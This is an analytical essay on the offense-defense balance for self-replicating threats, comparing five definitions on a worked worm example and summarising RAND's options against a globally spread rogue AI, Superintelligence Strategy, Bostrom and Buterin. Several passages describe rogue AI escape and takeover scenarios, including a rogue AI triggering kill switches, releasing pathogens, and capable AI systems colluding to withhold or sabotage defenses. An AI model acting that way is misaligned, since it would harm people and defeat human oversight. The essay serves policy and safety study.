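Drexler suggested defending against gray goo with "active shields", tiny machines that would patrol the environment much as white blood cells patrol the body. Shields that multiply freely could become gray goo themselves, but if they don't multiply freely, defenders need a fleet large enough for the whole attack. As a middle course, Phoenix and Drexler's desktop factories could double in number and make defensive machines that can't copy themselves. Production would then grow exponentially without releasing self-replicating machines into the wild.

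*The Four Pillars* speculates that defenders may not need machines. Antibiotics and antivirals mostly work by sticking to some essential part of a microbe and jamming it. Any self-replicating system needs complicated machinery, so the essay suggests that some simple molecule could always jam it, and that defenders who can mass-produce any molecule should win even against gray goo. An attacker could also use such molecules against people, but the molecules don't multiply, so each extra victim would require more of them. This appealing argument leaves out the time defenders would need to identify the machinery, find a molecule that spares everything else, and deliver it wherever the replicators are, all while the attack is doubling.

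### RAND on countering a rogue AI

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three things the United States could do alone and at short notice if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world: destroy electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shut down the internet, or release other AI programs to fight the hostile one.

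A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. Vermeer estimated that one explosion would deliver a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, though the power grid might fail. Other nuclear states would probably see the explosions as a first strike.

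Shutting down the internet would lower the AI's R without removing the copies that already exist. The United States might be able to switch off the root servers of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, because 9 of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters there, though software can use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would disrupt more, since the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables carry most traffic. But the world has more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and satellites and private links. Even if a shutdown succeeded, people would have to remove the existing copies without using the internet.

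The third option is a defense that replicates itself. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to as many machines as possible, modify themselves to suit new environments and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The alternative is a hunter/killer AI that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would have to break into machines, including ones the rogue AI already controls and may have secured.

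Either program would ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove it afterwards. But the rogue AI might find and trigger the switch, as Marcus Hutchins unknowingly did with WannaCry's, so Vermeer treats it as optional for digital vermin. He also doubts that a hunter under full human control could match a program that nobody controls.

A rogue AI has to steal its computing power machine by machine, but governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centers. The hunter would then have a far larger starting number in the catch-up calculation, which can matter more than growing slightly faster. This advantage helps only if the hunter exists before the outbreak, because developing and testing one would add months to d.

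Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, though he rates the AI programs as more promising than the other two. He thinks governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. He assumed an extreme opponent, already spread worldwide and able to survive without people, and left out local measures such as segmenting networks and cutting power to data centers. His conclusion therefore doesn't cover a weaker system in its first weeks, when local measures could still bring R below 1.

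## How offense dominance could be defined for attacks that replicate

People who call a field offense-dominant may mean that attacking is cheap, that it benefits the attacker, that a small effort does great harm, or that nobody can stop it. These properties tend to occur together for bombs but often don't for replicating attacks, because the same worm can be cheap to build, useless to its maker, and very destructive in one country but harmless in another.

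Two of the five definitions compared here are published. Slayton's weighs value against cost, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's is based on what happens as both sides spend more. The other three were built for this comparison from the cost ratio and the epidemic model. The first compares entry cost with containment cost, the second measures harm per dollar of attack, and the third depends on whether defenders can afford containment.

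The test case is a worm like the one in the earlier cost example, but here it attacks two countries. It costs $1 million to build and release, starts on 10 of each country's 10 million machines, and does $1,000 of harm to each machine it infects. Its R0 is 3, and every $1 million spent on defense lowers R by 0.2.

| | Contained | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders spent | $10.5 million | $5 million |
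| R | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Machines hit | 100 | 8.0 million |
| Harm | $100,000 | $8.0 billion |

The countries differ only in what their defenders chose to spend.

### Entry cost against containment cost

The repaired cost ratio divides the entry cost by the cost of the cheapest defense that holds R at or below 1. In both countries, the ratio is $1 million divided by $10 million, or 0.1. If any value below 1 counts as offense dominance, offense dominates even in the country where the worm died out after 100 machines.

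Giving both countries the same score can be justified, because the balance is supposed to describe what each side could achieve by doing its best, and the country that didn't contain the attack didn't do its best. Calling the balance offense-dominant is harder to justify, since $10 million buys protection against $9.4 billion of harm.

A ratio of 0.1 is bad for defenders mainly if they have to pay for a new defense against each new worm. If one defense works against every worm of this kind, the two sides have spent the same amount after ten worms. This definition therefore requires measuring how long a defense lasts and how many attacks it covers, as well as the prices of attack and defense.

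### Whether the attack is worth its cost

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) proposes comparing offense and defense by the benefit of each minus its cost. Slayton applies this measure only to a specific operation between specific adversaries, because skill and goals vary so much.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions, so the cost ratio clearly favored defense. But both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither probably cared much about the cost. The attack delayed the program by less than three months, and Slayton calls it relatively ineffective. But if the program's value accrued evenly over the year, a delay of nearly three months would be worth more than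 $2 billion to the attackers, who could therefore have gained more than they spent despite the poor cost ratio.

The attackers behind Stuxnet spent most of their money on intelligence about how Iran ran its centrifuges, and copying a worm doesn't reduce that cost. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence about precise sabotage than about worms meant to reach as many machines as possible.

Whether offense dominates for the test worm depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal attacker earns $1 per infected machine, about what WannaCry's makers collected. A destructive attacker values each dollar of harm at a dollar. The defenders' benefit is the harm they prevent, compared with having no defense.

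| Value minus cost | Contained | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | −$1.0 million | +$7.0 million |
| Destructive attacker | −$0.9 million | +$8.0 billion |
| Defenders | +$9.4 billion | +$1.4 billion |

Neither attacker gains anything in the contained country. In the uncontained one, the destructive attacker comes out ahead of the defenders, but the criminal's $7 million is tiny compared with the defenders' $1.4 billion. Taken literally, the criminal's result favors defense, even though the worm has just hit 80% of the machines in that country.

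Slayton's definition is more useful for predicting who will attack than for predicting how much damage the attack will do. A criminal and a government may both lose interest in a worm that gains them too little. The definition is hardest to apply to the people most likely to want an uncontrollable attack, because their values are the hardest to measure.

Costs are also hard to measure. Slayton's study of one heavily publicized attack produced only order-of-magnitude estimates, partly because intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. She asked an organizer of a National Security Agency defense exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, but the organizers didn't record this because counting would have distracted the attackers.

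### What happens as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask which side gains when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. They start from a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. One can then raise both investments, keeping their ratio fixed, and see whether the attacker's expected success rises or falls.

In one of their models, both sides search the same software for flaws. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. If the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to end up with

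A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. The middle column below applies this formula to software with ten flaws. The last column adds a calculation for an attacker who needs only one flaw, as the maker of a worm might.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

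At first, more searching for flaws helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of invasion, where small armies leave gaps in the line that larger armies fill. Suppose a front has ten possible points of attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and breaking through takes a two-to-one advantage. On average, 1.2 units get through if both armies have two units, and none get through if both have five.

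The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point stops the attack there.
- With enough money, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less money, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something substantial if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20, so growth in spending keeps favoring offense.

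Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, and their result only partly carries over to replicating attacks. Replication makes the task harder for defenders who are looking for flaws. In the table, when each side finds nine flaws instead of five, the average number that the attacker has found and the defender has missed falls by almost two-thirds, but the chance that there is at least one barely falls. A replicating attack may need only one, so defenders gain much less from their search until they have found nearly every flaw.

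Replication makes defenders' task easier when they are protecting machines. An attacker gains little from infecting a single machine if R is below 1, so defenders need to protect only enough machines to reach the containment threshold, rather than all of them.

At very high spending, the outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how much transmission the defense can block. Suppose that each time both sides double their budgets, R0 rises by 1 and the share of transmission that gets past the defense halves. In the last column, that share never falls below 20%, as with a vaccine that stops only 80% of infections.

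| Budgets | R0 | R, if the defense can keep improving | R, if 20% always gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 times | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 times | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 times | 7 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

With a ceiling on how effective the defense can be, spending helps the defenders for a while and then helps the attackers again. The numbers are invented, but they show that defense wins at high spending, as Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, only if the defense can approach perfection or the replicator's ability to spread is limited.

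Their model also has only one round, in which both sides commit what they have. It can't represent reinforcements, so it can't represent an attack that turns its victims into new attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't tested this in depth.

For each country, the definition measures how R changes when both sides double their spending. In the uncontained country, the defenders' extra $5 million lowers R by 1, so defense gains unless the attacker's extra $1 million raises R0 from 3 to at least 4. In the contained country, the attacker would have to raise R0 to 5.1 to keep R from falling. Anyone using the definition has to find out how much more infectious the worm would be if the attacker spent more, and the result still wouldn't show which country has the worm contained today.

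### Harm per dollar of attack

Offense dominance could also be defined as the harm an attack is expected to do divided by what the attacker spends. A bomb that costs $1 million and does $5 million of harm scores 5. The worm scores 0.1 in the contained country and about 8,000 in the uncontained one, so this definition clearly separates the two cases.

The score has to be an average over the whole attack. In the uncontained country, spending another $1,000 to infect one more machine by hand adds almost no harm, because the worm would reach most machines anyway. In the contained country, the same $1,000 leads to ten infections and $10,000 of harm. A score based on only the next dollar spent would make the contained country look like the better place to attack.

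The average can stay above 1 even when R is below 1, because ordinary attacks can also do more harm than they cost. An attacker who spends $11 million in the contained country, mostly on infecting machines by hand, hits about 100,000 machines and does $100 million of harm. That is a score of 9, in the same range as the bomb's.

A growing attack's score, unlike that of other attacks, rises with the number of reachable targets, so a country can look more offense-dominant just because it owns more computers.

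The definition also leaves out the cost of defense. A government could bring the worm's score to zero by banning computers. Because the score is an average, it can be low even when a rare success would be disastrous. If only one attempt in a thousand works, the score in the uncontained country falls to 8, close to the bomb's, although that one success would still do $8 billion of harm.

### Whether defenders can afford containment

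The remaining definition counts defense as dominant if defenders can afford to hold R below 1 against the most dangerous replicator an attacker could release. *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes* provides part of the information needed to apply this definition, a curve for what society pays per day to hold R at a given level. The cost rises more and more steeply as R falls. The paper uses this curve to look for the path of R that minimizes the combined cost of control and infections. The definition depends only on whether defenders can afford to keep R just below 1 for as long as the threat lasts.

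For the test worm, the answer is yes in both countries. The uncontained country suffered a disaster that it could have prevented cheaply, with eight million machines infected. One can call that a failure of politics or coordination rather than a result of the offense-defense balance, but the harm is the same. As the example of the two hospitals showed, a group can sometimes afford a defense that isn't worth buying for any member acting alone.

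The answer also depends on the geographic scale at which one measures R. *Self-similarity in pandemic spread and fractal containment policies* (2024) shows that an outbreak is certain to end if, at some scale, the average infected region infects fewer than one other, even when R0 between individuals is above 1. Suppose a disease infects 5,000 people in every town it reaches, but each infected town passes it to only 0.8 others on average. One introduction then reaches an average of five towns, or 25,000 people, before the outbreak ends. A defender may be able to afford to limit travel between towns even if it can't afford to stop transmission inside every town.

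Some outbreaks are hard to classify as contained or uncontained, because people protect themselves as the danger grows. In the model of *Economics and Epidemics* (2026), susceptible people cut back their activity to avoid infection, and exponential growth gives way to a roughly linear "slow burn". If R0 is 3 and people cut their risky contacts to a third, R is about 1. The outbreak then continues without accelerating, and people keep losing work and company because of their caution. A fair test of affordability has to include these losses, which a count of infections leaves out.

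The best available replicator is the hardest thing to measure. Defenders can test their protection against known worms and diseases, but an attacker may have a more effective one, and defenders may learn of it only after its release. A finding of defense dominance can therefore stop being true without anyone noticing.

### The same worm, several verdicts

| Definition | Contained | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|
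| Entry cost divided by containment cost | offense | offense |
| Value minus cost, criminal attacker | defense | defense |
| Value minus cost, destructive attacker | defense | offense |
| Both sides double their spending | defense gains unless R0 reaches 5.1 | defense gains unless R0 reaches 4 |
| Harm per dollar of attack | defense | offense |
| Affordable containment | defense | defense |

The top and bottom rows contradict each other in both countries, but both are accurate because attacking is cheaper than defending and defending is still cheap. A reader who hears only "offense-dominant" can't tell whether defenders pay more than attackers or lose to them.

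Lohn doubts that anyone should try to settle on one definition of offense dominance. In cyber conflict, he says, the balance between offense and defense might refer to money, damage, coercion or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and found the field too varied for a single answer about how AI will affect it. He thinks it is more useful to ask how a new technology shifts the balance, since defenders want to shift it in their favor wherever it stands now.

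That is good advice for most attacks, but it is less useful for attacks that replicate. A small shift when R is near the containment threshold of 1 can matter more than a large shift when R is far from it, so judging a shift's importance requires knowing R.

The 2026 forum essay with the invented countries goes further and denies that there is a single balance. In one example, a country builds impenetrable border walls to keep out one neighbor's army. Another neighbor has a contagious weapon that it never dared to use, for fear that the disease would spread back. The walls remove that fear, so a defense against one enemy makes another enemy's attack more attractive. Adding up the balances between pairs of countries would require weighting them, and the essay acknowledges that there is no agreed method for doing so.

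Still, the essay's argument is strongest for rivals who could each attack the other. When the concern is a terrorist or an escaped AI system, it is usually clear who is defending. The attack then has a definite R in the population it could spread through, which is enough to judge whether offense dominates for that attack and that population.

### Whether the balance ever changes much

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that technology rarely changes the balance between offense and defense. The share of the world's people killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers haven't taken over the internet and defenders haven't eliminated them. Tabarrok suggests that attackers are usually defenders too. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker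 has secrets to protect, so a new technology tends to help and hurt the same people.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, makes four objections:

- War deaths don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War.
- A temporary advantage can be enough. A people that has been conquered gains nothing if the conqueror's advantage later fades.
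- An AI system might not need to defend itself against its own weapon. It could poison the air without needing to breathe.
- The worst wars have become deadlier, even if the average hasn't changed.

The last point is weak because the rise may reflect wars that involve more countries at once. A reader of O'Keefe's reply pointed out that seventeenth-century wars could be just as destructive locally. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it hardly shows in world figures because it involved a small part of the world.

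O'Keefe's second objection matters most for replicating attacks. One period with R above 1 is enough for a replicator to spread, and it may do most of its harm before defenders restore the old balance. Some of that harm, such as the extinction of a species or the persistence of a bacterium in the soil, would be permanent.

Tabarrok's explanation holds for governments that fear blowback from a contagious weapon, but not for people who want to die with their victims, or for an AI system that releases a pathogen. His evidence is also of little use for detecting thresholds. If a series of improvements moved R from 0.3 to 0.9, outbreaks would still be small and the record would look stable, but the next improvement could start an epidemic. Tabarrok allows that such thresholds may exist and asks for evidence that one is near. His request is reasonable, and measuring R would be a better way to meet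 it than waiting for an outbreak.

### Restricting access or spreading defenses

Each definition suggests a different priority for governments. The entry-cost ratio favors making attacks more expensive and containment cheaper. Slayton's definition favors reducing what attackers gain, and she also argues that governments should help fix software flaws instead of stockpiling them for attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result suggests that governments should not stop partway through closing gaps, since defenders may benefit only after most are closed. Backups and other measures that make each infection less damaging lower harm per dollar, even though they leave R unchanged.

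People disagree most sharply over whether to restrict dangerous technology or rely on widespread defense. If nobody can contain the worst replicators, only the entry cost prevents an attacker from causing a catastrophe, so restricting access takes priority.

*Superintelligence Strategy* takes roughly this position, arguing that defense-dominant technology should spread freely and that technology that is both offense-dominant and potentially catastrophic should be restricted. It argues that AI is unlikely to help defenders enough, because cures take longer to develop than pathogens, and because power grids and water systems can run outdated software for years when they can't stop for an update or their supplier has gone out of business. The paper proposes tracking advanced AI chips, protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, and having AI companies detect and block malicious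 use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more general argument in his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asked what would happen if one ball were a technology that let almost anyone destroy civilization. Some people would use it, so he argued that only very effective policing and global governance could prevent disaster. His most extreme example is a "freedom tag" that everyone wears, which continuously uploads video and sound for machines to check. He used it to illustrate what safety might require, and acknowledged that such a system could go badly wrong.

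The chance that someone releases an uncontainable replicator depends heavily on how many groups can build one, which supports the concern about access. Suppose each such group has a 0.1% chance of releasing one in a given year. With 10,000 groups, a release within the year is almost certain. With 100, the chance is about 10%, and with 10 it is about 1%. Restricting access also requires cooperation from only a few chipmakers, laboratories and AI companies, whereas containment may depend on millions of people who each have little reason to pay for it.

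Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to build defenses that work no matter who is in charge. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the new virus within a day of its sequencing. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. That is enough to bring the average number of people each infected person infects below one, and the disease disappears in two months.

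The scenario is plausible for many diseases. If the 60% neither catch nor spread the virus and people mix at random, R falls to 40% of what it would otherwise be. If mass deployment of air cleaning has already cut transmission by 68%, as an earlier estimate suggested, the two together contain any disease with an R0 below about 8. That includes the original strain of COVID-19, whose R0 was well below 8, but not measles.

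Buterin argues against relying on control because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He argues that government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. Restrictions also give an advantage to anyone who cheats. Defenses distributed across the whole population would still work after a secret leaked, and would protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

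Buterin (2025) applies the same reasoning to advanced AI in *My response to AI 2027*. He criticizes a forecast in which AI systems kill everyone with biological weapons, because it gives the attackers extraordinary technology and leaves the defenders with today's, even though by its own account medicine would be good enough to cure cancer by 2029. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects that AI systems would also be inventing the defenses. If the best ones were working together against humanity, they could withhold a crucial defense or build it badly. Buterin's argument therefore depends on defenders having capable AI that the attacker doesn't control.

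The two sides' positions overlap. *Superintelligence Strategy* favors spreading defensive technology, and Buterin would accept some control over access. If liability rules proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. In one version, industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI system takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. That would give the two hospitals a reason to protect each other, because each would have to pay for the damage its own machines did.

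They differ mainly on the yearly cost of holding R below 1 against the worst replicator that attackers could build. Researchers can measure parts of this cost. Trials in whole buildings could show how much transmission continues despite lamps, filters and masks, and tests on isolated networks could show how fast an AI-driven worm spreads through machines with normal protection. If affordable defenses stop 90% of a disease's transmission, they contain anything with an R0 below 10, and governments need to restrict only what might exceed that. If they stop half, anything with an R0 above 2 still spreads, and the case for restricting access becomes much stronger.

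The answer will probably differ between replicators. Phones that install updates automatically may be cheap to protect, but millions of television boxes that never receive updates may be impossible to protect at any reasonable price. Nobody can safely run the trial for mirror bacteria, so the decision to restrict them has to be made without its results.
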